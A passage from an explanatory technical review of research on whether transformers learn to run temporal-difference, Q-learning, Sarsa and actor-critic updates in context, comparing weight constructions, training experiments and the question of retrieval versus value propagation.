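The theorem shows only that such weights exist. To find out whether training produces them, Wang and colleagues generated random tasks from Boyan's chain, a standard test environment for reinforcement learning algorithms. Their version has ten states. From most states the process moves one or two places forward, with probabilities that differ from task to task, and from the last state it jumps to a random one. Each task also has its own random rewards and a random four-number feature vector for every state. The context holds 30 transitions, and γ is 0.9.

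The network had three linear attention layers that shared one P matrix and one Q matrix. With four features, each matrix is 9 × 9, and training could change all 162 weights. The training signal was an ordinary TD error on the network's output for the query state. It pushed the network towards accurate values without specifying how the layers should compute them. Training covered 4,000 random reward processes, with 320 weight updates on each, and took about 20 minutes on an ordinary processor.

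The construction with C equal to the identity has nine nonzero weights, one in P and eight in Q. The learned matrices, averaged over 30 training runs with different random seeds, closely matched this pattern. The corner entry of P grew while its other entries stayed near zero, and the two diagonals of Q moved to opposite values. Wang and colleagues divided each matrix by its largest entry before comparing them, so the match applies to the pattern of the weights and does not establish the step size. The 15-layer network whose error fell as its context grew also used weights of this form, so the fall in its error does reflect TD.

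The residual gradient method was a serious alternative to TD. It uses the same TD error but adjusts the estimates for both the state and its successor to reduce that error. The same architecture can implement it if Q has two more nonzero blocks, in the rows below the first two, but training didn't fill those blocks. Reinforcement learning researchers generally prefer TD to the simple form of residual gradient, so training produced the method that people had already found to work better.

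The pattern also appeared with two and four layers, and in a harder family of tasks based on CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole. Those tasks varied the masses, pole length and gravity, and used a context of 250 transitions. After 10,000 of these tasks, the weights again matched the construction, with some noise.

When each layer had its own weights, the network matched the construction less exactly. The first layer came close, but in later layers the block of Q that handles successors faded. Wang and colleagues suggest that the layers take on slightly different roles. A simpler explanation for the last layer is that this block affects only the bottom entries of the transition columns, which no later layer reads. The network's values were still close to those of batch TD.

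The TD weights did not emerge from training when Wang and colleagues used the same features in every task, or the same starting distribution and transition probabilities. They interpret this to mean that TD emerges only if the tasks are difficult enough. This makes sense for fixed features, because the network can identify each state by its features and the chain always runs in the same direction, so the weights can store roughly which states lie ahead. It is less obvious why fixing only the dynamics has the same effect, since the features still change from task to task.

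Wang and colleagues compared the transformers with a recurrent network, which reads the transitions one at a time and carries a summary forward. In the linear version, the output is a sum of contributions from each transition, so the network can't multiply the features of one transition by those of another, which a TD update requires. They also trained a nonlinear version with three layers. Its error on the training tasks fell and stayed low, but rose when they gave it longer contexts. A network can evidently do fairly well on this training task without learning to use its context, so good training performance alone would not have shown that the transformers were running TD. But the recurrent network had a hidden state of only four numbers, so the result is weak evidence about larger recurrent networks.

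### With one layer, TD is retrieval

A network with a single layer starts from value estimates of zero, so the successors contribute nothing to its only update. Its answer is

V(s_q) = (α/n) Σᵢ rᵢ φ(sᵢ)·φ(s_q)

This is a sum of immediate rewards, each weighted by how similar its state is to the query. Wang and colleagues correctly describe it as one step of TD. It is also reward retrieval, with the inner product of the features as the kernel. It differs from kernel regression only in that the weights don't add up to one and can be negative. In the two-episode prompt, this network would give s1 a value of zero, as the table shows after one layer.

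In trained one-layer networks, the weights settled on a simpler version of the construction with no successor block in Q. That block could not have affected the answer, because in a single layer it acts only through the successor slot of the query column, which is empty. The lower-left block of Q could have made a difference, because it compares the query with the states that transitions led to, but training left it near zero too.

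The same training procedure on the same kind of task produced retrieval in one-layer networks and value propagation in networks with two or more layers. This is probably the paper's most useful result for choosing between the two hypotheses. It suggests that which method a transformer uses may depend on how many rounds of computation it has available, and that we can infer little about a deep network from seeing retrieval in a shallow one.

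### Why training might favour these weights

The networks learned to perform TD without being explicitly programmed to, and two theoretical results partly explain why. The first, from Wang and colleagues' original paper, is about an invariant set, which is a set of weights that training cannot leave once it enters. They consider one-layer networks and the average update over all tasks, and assume that the features are independent of the rewards and dynamics and have a symmetric distribution. Under these conditions, one invariant set consists of the weights for which P has a single nonzero corner and the two left-hand blocks of Q are multiples of the identity. Some weights in this set make the network perform one step of TD.

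The theorem does not show that training enters the set, or that it ends at the members that perform TD. It also covers only the one-layer case, where TD and reward retrieval coincide. It therefore helps explain why the weights are orderly, but not why deeper networks propagate value.

Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis to deep networks. They study the size of the average weight change that a training step would make:

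J(θ) = ‖ E[ ( r + γ TF(s′) − TF(s) ) ∇TF(s) ] ‖

TF(s) is the transformer's answer for state s, θ denotes its weights, and ∇TF(s) is the gradient of that answer with respect to θ. J cannot be negative, so any weights that make it zero minimise it globally. For the TD weights, the average TD error of the network's own answers is at most γᴸ times the largest reward, where L is the number of layers. The gradient grows no faster than L². Because γᴸ shrinks faster than L² grows, J approaches zero as the network gets deeper.

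The proof needs strong assumptions. All layers share the same weights, attention is linear, and most entries of P and Q are zero from the start. Each state has its own coordinate, and the prompt lists every state once, along with the exact average of its possible successors. The network therefore receives a complete description of the environment instead of a sample of experience.

J is zero wherever the average update is zero, so the fact that the TD weights globally minimise J means only that training has no tendency, on average, to move away from them. Any other weights that computed exact values would also make J zero. So would all-zero weights, if the assumptions allowed them, because the gradient would vanish even though the network always output zero. The theorem shows that training could stop at the TD weights, and the experiments have to show that it does.

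In those experiments, 30-layer networks trained on 20,000 tasks reached the TD weights. They also did so when Wang, Chandra and Zhang replaced the TD training target with the Monte Carlo return, and the remaining noise in the weights looked similar in both cases, so the original result can't be explained by a network copying the TD algorithm that trained it. But the prompts listed states and their average successors rather than episodes, so a network couldn't have averaged observed returns, whatever its training target.

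Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) relax some of these assumptions in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*. They apply one linear layer repeatedly and append its output to the prompt each time. The appended columns contain successive versions of w, so each pass performs one batch TD update on an ordinary sampled trajectory. They prove that the error shrinks geometrically with the number of passes until it reaches a floor, which falls roughly in proportion to d/n as the context grows.

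Xie and colleagues trained this model on 5,000 random versions of Boyan's chain, with 16 passes per prompt and every weight free to change. The learned weights, averaged over ten seeds, again showed the block pattern of the construction. But their proof that the TD weights minimise a training loss fixes most of the weights at zero and applies in the limit of many passes.

Zhao and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches the TD weights from any starting point, but only after replacing the training objective. Their auxiliary objective specifies what a single update should do to an arbitrary input vector, and they fix P in advance. This is closer to training the network to perform TD than to having TD emerge from training on value prediction.

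### Is "TD" more than a label?

Sceptics about learning inside activations have a good argument against a looser version of this claim. Take any linear layer W₀ and add the output of linear attention for a query vector q:

W₀q + Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) = ( W₀ + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ ) q

The identity holds for all keys k and values v, including random ones, so it describes every linear attention layer. Its right-hand side looks like a layer with newly updated weights, but calling the sum a learning step explains nothing unless the added vectors are the ones a particular learning algorithm would use.

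Similar outputs are also weak evidence that a network computes values the way TD does. Zhao and colleagues prove that if training rewards only the value estimate on which repeated updates eventually settle, it cannot determine the step size, because a range of step sizes leads to the same final estimate. In their experiment, a network trained mainly on its final answer came within 0.04 of TD's estimate after 30 updates, but its intermediate estimates were off by as much as 0.63. This ambiguity is mild, since every network in the range still runs TD. An experimenter who saw only final answers would know even less, because solving the Bellman equation directly would give the same values without a sequence of updates.

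The reply to the sceptic is to look at the weights. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) did this for ordinary prediction problems. It described weights that make a linear attention layer perform one step of gradient descent, then showed that training produces them. Wang and colleagues' result is similar. To perform TD, the network must compare states with their successors, using opposite signs on two blocks of Q, and write the result where the rewards were. Most settings of the 162 weights would not do this. Once the learned weights match the ones TD requires, the theorem specifies what every layer computes on every prompt, including untested ones.

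The match is approximate, so the trained network runs TD approximately. Wang and colleagues also compared the behaviour of the trained networks with that of batch TD, looking at their values, the best linear fit to those values, and their response to small changes in the query. For linear attention, they treat these behavioural measures as secondary to the weights. For softmax attention, they had only these measures, and the results were mixed. The values stayed close to TD's, but the responses to query changes did not match well until the researchers switched to tasks whose true values were linear in the features.

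### From these networks to others

The weight-level evidence applies only to the networks whose weights the researchers examined. A construction shows what a transformer could do with certain weights, but it is not evidence that another trained model has those weights. Wang and colleagues also construct weights for residual gradient, TD(λ) (which spreads each correction over earlier states), and average-reward TD, but they leave open whether training would produce any of these.

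In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, training didn't find a solution that the architecture could express. They designed a way to compress a context into a few vectors from which a network can still reproduce TD's successive estimates, then trained standard softmax transformers to do the compression. With 24 vectors, the two hand-built versions had errors of 0.10 and 0.03, while the trained versions' errors stayed between 0.50 and 0.63. Adding vectors beyond the first handful didn't help the trained versions. Longer training might have narrowed the gap, but a proof that a solution exists would have been a poor guide to what these networks learned.

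*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) raises the same objection about language models. The gradient-descent constructions it examines consist mostly of zeros, whereas models such as LLaMA and GPT-J have far fewer weights near zero, and their weights keep changing throughout training. The difference in zeros doesn't rule out the same computation, because a model that represented the same features in rotated coordinates could perform it exactly with hardly any weights equal to zero. The more basic problem is that nobody has shown that training on text prediction produces the constructed weights. The experiments on Boyan's chain can't show this, because those networks were trained only on value prediction.

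The prompt format also made the task easier. Each column already contains a state, its successor and the reward, with the discount factor applied. The successor's features use the same coordinates as the state's, so one inner product is enough to match the end of one transition with the start of another. A language model reading a log of experience receives these items as separate tokens, so it would first have to gather them in one place and recognise that two descriptions refer to the same state. Attention can do both, but the model needs additional layers and has to learn how.

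Linear attention and the mask limited which alternatives to value propagation the networks could learn. Without a softmax, a layer can't concentrate its weight on the closest transition when the features overlap, as they do with four features for ten states, so the networks couldn't easily have become the nearest-neighbour predictors that appeared in other training experiments. The mask treats the transitions as an unordered set, whereas Wang and colleagues' construction for TD(λ) needs a mask that encodes their order. At λ = 1, TD(λ) becomes Monte Carlo, which learns from whole returns. Training therefore favoured propagating value over adding up rewards by similarity, and TD over residual gradient, but it did not test propagation against looking up the closest transition or averaging returns. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) proves a softmax version of the theorem but leaves sampled trajectories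 to future work.

Finally, the policy was fixed throughout, so in the two-episode prompt these networks could approach a value of 0.45 for s1 but not 0.9. Reaching 0.9 requires separate values for up and down at s2, which *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* tries to compute with a version of Q-learning. These networks don't do this, because the prompt contains no actions and the update contains no maximum.

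## From state values to the values of actions

A network that evaluates one fixed policy can treat the next state's value as a single number. To estimate the value of acting well, a network has to compare the actions available in the next state and back up the value of the best one. It compares them using estimates that are still changing, so an early error can lead it to back up the wrong action's value.

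The behaviour policy may also have chosen badly. In the two-episode prompt, the agent that came from s1 went down at s2 and reached the dead end. A method that backs up the value of the recorded next action carries that mistake into its estimate for s1. Q-learning doesn't, because it backs up the value of the best action at s2, whatever the agent did there. Researchers call this off-policy learning.

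The linear attention layers that perform TD can't take the maximum over action values on their own. Each layer only multiplies and adds its inputs, so any stack of them computes a polynomial. A maximum is not a polynomial, because it switches abruptly from one action to another when their values cross. A softmax can approximate that switch as closely as we like if its scores are large enough.

### A softmax that weighs the next actions

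In *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*, published in October 2026, Mo, Zhao and Kong combine the two kinds of attention. Their features φ(s,a) describe a state and an action together, and the value estimate is Q(s,a) = w·φ(s,a). The prompt has one column for each transition, containing the features of the state and action, the reward and a copy of the current weights w. Next to it is one column for each action available in the next state, whether or not the agent ever tried that action. The last column contains w again. With 20 transitions and four actions, the prompt has 101 columns.

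The first layer uses softmax attention. For transition i, it gives each candidate action a in the next state the weight

πᵢ(a) = exp(Q(s′ᵢ,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s′ᵢ,b)/τ)

A lower temperature τ puts more weight on the action with the highest estimate. The layer averages the candidates' features with these weights and stores the average, φ̄ᵢ, in the transition's column. Because Q is linear in the features, w·φ̄ᵢ is the weighted average of the candidates' values.

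The second layer uses linear attention. Its score for each transition is the TD error

δᵢ = rᵢ + γ w·φ̄ᵢ − w·φᵢ

and it uses these errors to correct the weights in the last column:

w ← w + (α/n) Σᵢ δᵢ φᵢ

The network outputs the new w, so one pass through both layers performs exactly one round of Q-learning with a softened maximum, using all n transitions at once.

In the two-episode prompt, suppose every state and action has its own coordinate, and choose α so that each correction applies in full. Starting from w = 0, the first pass sets Q(s2, up) to 1 and leaves the other estimates at 0. A second pass over the same transitions, with the new w in the prompt, gives (s1, right) a value that depends on the temperature:

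| τ | Weight on up at s2 | Estimate of Q(s1, right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.658 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.793 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.894 |
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | 0.900 |

Q-learning would give 0.9. At very high temperatures the weights become nearly equal, and the estimate falls to 0.45, which is what backing up the average action value would give.

Mo, Zhao and Kong prove that the difference between the network's update and Q-learning's shrinks exponentially as τ falls. The rate depends on the gap between the best action and the second-best, so their bound is weak when two actions nearly tie. But a near tie has little effect on the backed-up value, because the two actions have almost the same value. An action that is worse than the best by g lowers the backup by at most g·exp(−g/τ), which is never more than about 0.37τ.

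### Training and the cost of a low temperature

To test whether training produces these weights, Mo, Zhao and Kong generated random environments with nine states, four actions and γ = 0.5. For each environment, they drew random features and a random w, recorded 20 steps and used a teacher algorithm to compute the softened Q-learning update. The training loss was the squared difference between the network's output and the teacher's new w, with no target for the first layer's attention weights.

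After 46.4 million environments at τ = 0.2, the network's updates differed from the teacher's by about 0.013%, and its attention favoured the highest-valued action in 99.99% of transitions. The learned scale of the scores was 4.95, close to the correct scale, 1/τ = 5. The scale is better evidence than the 99.99% agreement that the network had learned the teacher's calculation, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which action comes first. After 320,000 environments, agreement had already reached 95%, although the scale was only 1.35.

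Lower temperatures bring the update closer to Q-learning but make it harder to learn. Near a solution, the number of gradient steps needed to reduce the remaining error by a given factor grows as τ⁻⁵ in the worst case, so halving the temperature τ multiplies it by 32.

A rough calculation explains the fifth power. When one action is clearly best, it gets nearly all the weight even if the scale is somewhat wrong, so the example provides almost no training signal about the scale. The useful examples are those where the two best actions are within about τ of each other, and these examples make up a share of the data proportional to τ. In them, an error in the scale changes the backed-up value by an amount proportional to τ². The training signal depends on the square of that change, which is proportional to τ⁴, and multiplying by the share of useful examples gives τ⁵.

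The theorem covers plain gradient descent starting near the solution, in a reduced network with only the six blocks of weights that the update requires. The experiments used a different optimiser but showed the same difficulty. After training on 20.5 million environments, reduced networks had learned a scale of 4.99 at τ = 0.2, almost exactly right, but only 8.17 at τ = 0.1, where the target was 10. Their updates at τ = 0.1 were still within 0.08% of the teacher's because the scale seldom affects the result, which is also why it was hard to learn.

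### Returns in unseen environments

Mo, Zhao and Kong then froze the full networks and tested them in 512 new environments. Starting from w = 0, the agent took 20 steps, usually choosing the action with the highest estimate. The network took those transitions and w as input, and its output became the w for the next 20 steps. After 20,000 steps, the resulting policies had an average return of 0.479. The teacher algorithm reached 0.480, and the same batch method with a hard maximum reached 0.465. The optimal policy reached 0.529, and random actions averaged about zero. Ordinary Q-learning, which updates after every step, reached 0.523 when its step size shrank with the number of visits.

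So the network copied its teacher very closely, although the teacher was not an especially good learner. The copying also carried over from the random feature vectors used in training to test inputs in which every state and action had its own coordinate.

The returns are much weaker evidence on whether the maximum matters. Reduced networks earned 0.504 at τ = 1, 0.488 at τ = 0.2 and 0.483 at τ = 0.1, so performance fell as the update came closer to Q-learning. The environments probably explain this. With γ = 0.5, a reward two steps away counts only a quarter as much as an immediate one, and every action leads to a random mix of the nine states, so the agent has limited control over where it goes next. An inexact maximum would do more harm in a maze with a distant goal, where two moves might differ in value by only 0.1. Even at τ = 0.2, the softmax would then give the better move a weight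 of just 0.62.

The more serious limitation is that the prompt contains w, so the network receives a complete set of value estimates and improves it by one round. Starting from w = 0, one pass retrieves only immediate rewards, as a one-layer TD network does. A program outside the network has to feed the new w into the next pass to carry reward information further back.

The number of updates mattered more in the test than the amount of context. When the researchers gave a reduced network 5 transitions at a time instead of 20, its average return rose from 0.488 to 0.519. It saw the same 20,000 transitions in total but made 4,000 updates instead of 1,000.

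The attention mask lets each transition attend only to the candidate actions in its own next state, so the network never has to work out which state a transition led to. The mask also rules out Sarsa, because it hides which action the agent took next. This may have been important, because the agent in the training data chose the highest-valued action according to w about 92.5% of the time. A network that backed up the recorded next action would therefore usually have matched Q-learning. The experiment doesn't show whether training would favour Sarsa or Q-learning if both were available.

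### Sarsa and actor-critic

Sarsa avoids comparing actions by backing up the value of the action the agent took next. Liang and Lai prove that a single linear attention layer can perform a Sarsa update on a batch of transitions. The prompt again includes the current w, but each transition needs only one successor, so the layer can compute the TD errors directly.

Sarsa can still improve a policy, but only if the agent keeps collecting new data. The agent mostly follows its latest estimates, so the next batch contains better actions, and backing up their values gives better estimates. On a fixed record from an unskilled agent, such as the two-episode prompt, Sarsa's estimate for (s1, right) would stay at 0 however many times it processed the transitions.

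Liang and Lai also construct weights for an actor-critic method, which stores a policy separately from its value estimates. The policy, or actor, has its own weights λ and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(λ·φ(s,a)). The critic estimates state values. A positive TD error means that an action turned out better than the critic expected, and the method makes that action more likely by moving λ in the direction

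g(s,a) = φ(s,a) − Σ_b π(b|s) φ(s,b)

The term g is the difference between the features of the chosen action and the policy's average features over all actions. The average requires a softmax over actions, which a linear layer can't compute. Liang and Lai calculate g in advance and put it in the prompt, so their own code, not the transformer, compares the actions. When they supplied the raw features instead, the network no longer recovered the exact actor update.

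For both methods, training on a teacher's updates in 5,000 random environments produced the predicted weights, with a cosine similarity of 1.000 between the learned and constructed blocks. The convergence proof applies only if training starts close enough to the solution. In 100 unseen environments, the networks' returns closely followed their teachers' returns.

A more informative test used a cliff-walking task, in which the agent has to cross a grid without falling off a ledge. This is very different from moving among states at random. The frozen Sarsa network matched its teacher to two decimal places and found the shortest safe path. Learning only what values are typical in random environments would not explain this success, so the result supports the interpretation that the network learned the update rule itself.

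Without linear attention, a single head fell short of the teacher on the Sarsa task, whether it used softmax attention or ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero. Two ReLU heads matched the teacher. This is probably because TD errors can be negative. Softmax weights are always positive and a single ReLU head discards negative scores, but two ReLU heads can handle the positive and negative parts separately. This would also explain why Mo, Zhao and Kong use softmax attention to compare actions but linear attention to apply the corrections.

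### Planning over a whole episode

An earlier and more complicated construction needs no value estimates in the prompt. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) proves that a transformer can run UCB-VI, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and plans with it. UCB-VI counts how often each action led to each state, estimates the transition probabilities and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. It then backs up values from the last step of an episode to the first. The transformer does all of this from the raw history in one pass, as it chooses an action.

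The construction needs a large network. For episodes of H steps in an environment with S states and A actions, it uses 2H + 8 layers, and the width and number of attention heads both grow in proportion to HS²A. With nine states, four actions and ten-step episodes, that is 28 layers and an HS²A of 3,240. The update by Mo, Zhao and Kong needs only two layers with one head each, but those layers perform a single round of backups from values that the network already has.

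Lin, Bai and Mei tested trained transformers only on bandits. They prove that a network trained on enough examples will act like its teacher on similar tasks, but the proof doesn't cover how the network computes those actions, and they leave open which algorithm the trained networks had learned. In early experiments, the networks did poorly when the reward distribution changed or the runs became longer, as one might expect if they had learned something narrower than the teacher's algorithm.

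In *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, Lin and colleagues prove that one sufficiently large transformer block can perform a Q-learning update, including the maximum over next actions. They note that the proof doesn't guarantee that training will converge to the ideal solution.

### A memory the network fills itself

In the experiments with teacher updates, the experimenter decides how to store the values, so the network doesn't have to learn this. In *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026) let the network write its own memory. At each step, it reads a few latent tokens, which are vectors with no fixed meaning, and adds to one of them for use in the next step.

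Their construction stores a Q-table in one token per action. Each state s has its own unit vector u_s, perpendicular to the others, and the token for action a is

c_a = Σ_s Q(s,a) u_s

Multiplying c_a by u_s recovers Q(s,a). The prompt for each step lists the current state, the action, the reward, and the next state paired with every possible action. A two-layer transformer can look up the value of each of these pairs and attend to the highest. It can then compute the TD error and add the correction to the token of the action taken.

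Anand and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on 22,000 runs of tabular Q-learning, each 100 to 200 steps long, in random environments with up to eight states and four actions. The only training signal was the action that the Q-learner currently rated highest. On the Q-learner's trajectories, the trained network picked that action 87% of the time. An otherwise identical network, whose memory could hold only words from its vocabulary, picked it 46% of the time. The researchers could also read the Q-learner's Q-table from the latent tokens with a linear probe, although the training loss had no term for the tokens' contents.

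The comparison with the second network mainly shows that memory matters, since a single word per action is poorly suited to storing values for eight states. The comparison with other Q-learners is more relevant to distinguishing retrieval from propagation. The researchers ran Q-learning on the same trajectories with different discount factors. The network agreed most with the learner that used the teacher's discount factor of 0.9 and least with the one that used 0. A Q-learner with γ = 0 only averages immediate rewards, so this looks like evidence against reward retrieval.

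However, copying could produce the same pattern. At every step, the network's input includes the teacher's preferred action in the next state, immediately before the memory update. A network could store that preference and repeat it when the state recurs. Its agreement with the teacher would be high and rise over the episode, as Anand and colleagues observed. It would also match a discount factor of 0.9 best, because the teacher used 0.9. The decodable Q-table is only modest evidence against copying, because a record of the teacher's preferences, or of immediate rewards, would also correlate with the Q-values.

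Copying would not help a network that acts alone, because it would only be repeating its own earlier choices. When the network acted alone, with random actions 20% of the time, it earned 44% of the optimal return. Tabular Q-learning earned 55%, the network with discrete memory 34% and a random policy 29%. The network achieved a bit more than half of tabular Q-learning's improvement over random behaviour, and it kept improving well past the length of the longest episodes in its training data. It had evidently learned something from rewards. But a learner that only averaged immediate rewards could also beat a random policy, so this test doesn't establish that the network was backing up values.

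### How much of the work the network does

These systems differ in where the value estimates come from and in which part of the system compares the next actions:

| System | Source of the value estimates | Comparison of next actions | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mo, Zhao and Kong | Prompt | Network, with a mask that groups the candidates | Teacher's updated weights |
| Liang and Lai, Sarsa | Prompt | Not needed | Teacher's updated weights |
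| Liang and Lai, actor-critic | Prompt | Calculated in advance | Teacher's updated weights |
| Anand and colleagues | Tokens the network writes | Network, with the candidates listed in the prompt | Teacher's preferred action |
| Lin, Bai and Mei | Calculated from the history | Network, with hand-set weights | None for multi-step tasks |

In the networks of Mo, Zhao and Kong, attention weighs the next actions by their estimated value before backing them up. This is the clearest evidence that training can produce this step, which the state-value networks lacked. But these networks learned it from a teacher that performed the same step, whereas the TD networks were trained only to predict values accurately. The network of Anand and colleagues had to learn more on its own, and the evidence about what it learned is correspondingly weaker.

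Even perfect Q-learning can give the same answer as retrieval. Suppose a network reads the two-episode prompt once, in order, and performs an exact Q-learning update after each transition. When it processes the step from s1 to s2, every estimate is still zero, so Q(s1, right) stays at 0. The reward for going up from s2 appears only at the end of episode 2, and no transition from s1 follows it, so the network answers 0, as a retriever would. To reach 0.9, it would have to return to the step from s1 to s2 after learning the value of s2, either by reading the prompt again or by using another layer.

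## Why repeated retrieval can amount to value propagation

Once s2 has a value, the network can return to the step from s1 by making a second lookup. With softmax attention, this lookup can use exactly the same weights as the first and differ only in what it fetches. On this view, retrieval and value propagation are two ends of one scale. A network that looks up similar transitions once and averages their rewards is doing retrieval. If it writes the results back into the transitions and repeats the lookup, it propagates value, and the number of repeats determines how many steps back a reward can affect the values.

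### Retrieving errors instead of rewards

*Beyond Linear Attention* makes this idea precise with an algorithm it calls weighted softmax TD. Let x(s) be the feature vector of state s. For a query s, the algorithm gives transition i the weight

wᵢ(s) = exp(x(s)·x(sᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(x(s)·x(sⱼ))

These are the same softmax weights that make attention a kernel regression. The algorithm uses them to average TD errors, and adds the result to the current estimate:

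vₗ₊₁(s) = vₗ(s) + Σᵢ wᵢ(s) [ rᵢ + γ vₗ(s′ᵢ) − vₗ(sᵢ) ]

Here vₗ is the estimate after l layers. Each layer updates the estimates for every state in the context and for the query.

All estimates start at zero, so the first layer gives

v₁(s) = Σᵢ wᵢ(s) rᵢ

This is exactly a similarity-weighted average of the recorded rewards, so a single layer of TD is retrieval here too, as it was with linear attention. To see what the later layers do, it helps to rearrange the update:

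vₗ₊₁(s) = Σᵢ wᵢ(s) [ rᵢ + γ vₗ(s′ᵢ) ] + [ vₗ(s) − Σᵢ wᵢ(s) vₗ(sᵢ) ]

The first part is the retrieval formula with a backup as the stored outcome. The second part is the gap between the query's own estimate and the average estimate of the states it retrieved. If the kernel is so sharp that each state retrieves only its own records, the gap is zero, and two layers give

v₂(s) = Σᵢ wᵢ(s) rᵢ + γ Σᵢ wᵢ(s) Σⱼ wⱼ(s′ᵢ) rⱼ

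The last term is a nested lookup. It finds transitions that start at the query, then transitions that start where those ended, and averages the rewards of the second set. A third layer extends the lookup by one more transition.

In the transformer that runs this algorithm, each column of the prompt holds a state's features, its reward and two memory slots that start at zero. The first slot stores the current estimate of the state's value, and the second stores γ times the estimate for its successor. Each layer computes the TD error by adding the reward to the second slot and subtracting the first. The attention scores depend only on the features, which never change, so they are the same in every layer. Because the columns are in time order, a fixed shift after each layer can copy the new estimates one column back, where they serve as successor values. The network therefore finds a transition's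 successor by position and uses similarity to combine different visits to the same state.

### The two-episode prompt, layer by layer

In the two-episode prompt, right is the only recorded action at s1, so V(s1) for the behaviour policy equals Q(s1, right). With a sharp kernel and γ = 0.9, the estimates develop as follows:

| | Estimate for s1 | Estimate for s2 | What the lookup from s1 fetched |
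|---|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 0 | 0.5 | 0, the recorded reward |
| After two layers | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 |
| After three layers | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.45 = 0 |

So Q(s1, right) is 0 after one layer and 0.45 after two. The linear network discussed earlier reached only 0.225 after two layers, because its fixed step size closed half of the gap in each layer. The softmax weights sum to one for every state, so a state with a single record gets the full correction.

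In all three layers, s1 puts its whole attention weight on the same record, but the record's contents change between layers. The attention patterns don't show this change, so someone who looked only at them would see a nearest-neighbour lookup each time and might well conclude that the network was a pure retriever.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because similarity between states can be mistaken for a backup. If a fifth of s1's attention goes to the two records from s2, the first layer already returns 0.1 without any backup.

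Like the linear network, this one evaluates a fixed policy, so it would still need to compare the next actions to reach 0.9, for example with the softmax over candidates in *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*.

### How sharp the kernel has to be

Repeating a lookup is useful only if it brings the estimates closer to the true values. *Beyond Linear Attention* proves that it does, up to sampling error, if every state puts more than (1 + γ)/2 of its attention on its own records.

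The reasoning is short. Let m be the share of attention that a state puts on itself. After a layer, its new error contains at most 1 − m of its old error, another 1 − m from the other states it attended to, and γ from the successors. Each layer therefore multiplies the largest error by at most

2(1 − m) + γ

which is below 1 when m is above (1 + γ)/2. Sampling error adds a floor that falls as 1/√n with the length of the context, and extra layers can't remove it.

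At γ = 0.9 the threshold is 0.95, which is hard to reach. With ten equally common states, each with its own coordinate of length one, the hand-built weights give m = e/(e + 9), or about 0.23. The network would have to multiply its attention scores by about 5.2 to pass the threshold. Even with m = 1, the largest error is only guaranteed to fall by a tenth per layer.

Repeatedly retrieving errors can gradually separate the value estimates of states that look similar but have different values. Suppose A and B each have one record, both records end the episode, and the rewards are 1 and 0. Each state puts 0.6 of its attention on its own record and 0.4 on the other. After one layer, the estimates are 0.6 and 0.4, and a network that only averages outcomes would stop there. The second layer retrieves errors of 0.4 and −0.4, which moves the estimates to 0.68 and 0.32, and after ten layers they are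 about 0.95 and 0.05. But if A and B have identical features, each puts 0.5 on either record, and both estimates stay at 0.5 no matter how many layers follow. This also distorts the estimates of earlier states. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state that always leads to A gets a value of 0.45 instead of 0.9.

Extra layers improved the estimate in this case even though there was no later state to propagate value from. So improvement with depth isn't, on its own, evidence that the model is propagating reward backwards.

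*Beyond Linear Attention* also reports training a three-layer network, with weights shared across layers, on random versions of Boyan's chain. Over 3,000 sampled tasks, the network learned to add the reward and the discounted successor value and subtract the current value, as the construction does. The attention block resembled the construction over a wide range of kernel sharpness, but the part that computes the TD error did so only when attention was fairly concentrated. That makes sense, because when attention is spread out, the backup includes values from the wrong states.

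However, the architecture already included the shift that supplies successor values, and the researchers fixed some weights at zero so that no layer could overwrite the features or rewards. The theory of why training should find these weights is also fairly weak, because it shows only that they minimise a training loss in a limit where the context becomes infinitely long before the network becomes deep. One term in the bound grows as L(2 + γ)²ᴸ/n, which for 15 layers and γ = 0.9 is about 10¹⁵/n.

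### Kernel TD and smooth value functions

If neighbouring states have similar values, a broad kernel can be an advantage, because the network can estimate the value of a state it has never seen. He and colleagues rely on this. Their kernel is exponential but lacks the softmax normalisation:

κ(s, u) = exp(s·u/τ)

Each layer adds α Σᵢ κ(sᵢ, s) δᵢ to the estimate for state s, where δᵢ is the TD error of transition i and κ measures the similarity between states. The temperature τ controls how quickly this similarity changes with the state. One attention head compares recorded states with each other, and a second compares recorded successors with recorded states. Because the second head matches successors to records by content, the transitions can come from different episodes and in any order.

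He et al. wrote the attention weights by hand and trained only a coefficient that scales each layer's output. Their experiments therefore test whether the algorithm works, not whether training would produce it.

In the clearest demonstration, states lay on a square, and their values rose from 1 at the centre to about 1.57 at the corners. Each step halved the distance to the centre and added noise. The prompt contained 32 random transitions with their immediate rewards and no returns. A 30-layer network reproduced the shape of the value surface, with a mean error of 0.00034 after a constant offset was removed. The fit improved with more transitions and more layers. The test was favourable because the researchers built the true value function from the same kernel that the attention used.

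The offset comes from the query column, which has no successor state, so He and colleagues use a state of all zeros instead. This padding state has similarity κ(s, 0) = exp(0) = 1 to every state s, whereas in linear attention its similarity would be zero. The network therefore assigns the padding state a value and subtracts γ times that value from every answer. The order of the states is unaffected, so the network could still choose well between them, but its absolute values are wrong. Subtracting a constant c from every value also adds (1 − γ)c to the TD error, so the offset doesn't fully cancel there, although He and colleagues argue that it does.

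He and colleagues then tested the method on MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, using five domains with 50 goal configurations each. They created policies of varying quality by adding noise to near-optimal ones. The networks had 30 layers and read 1,000 transitions, with 39 numbers per state. They trained the coefficient on the noisiest policies and tested it on the others. TD errors fell in all five domains, while a linear transformer failed to converge.

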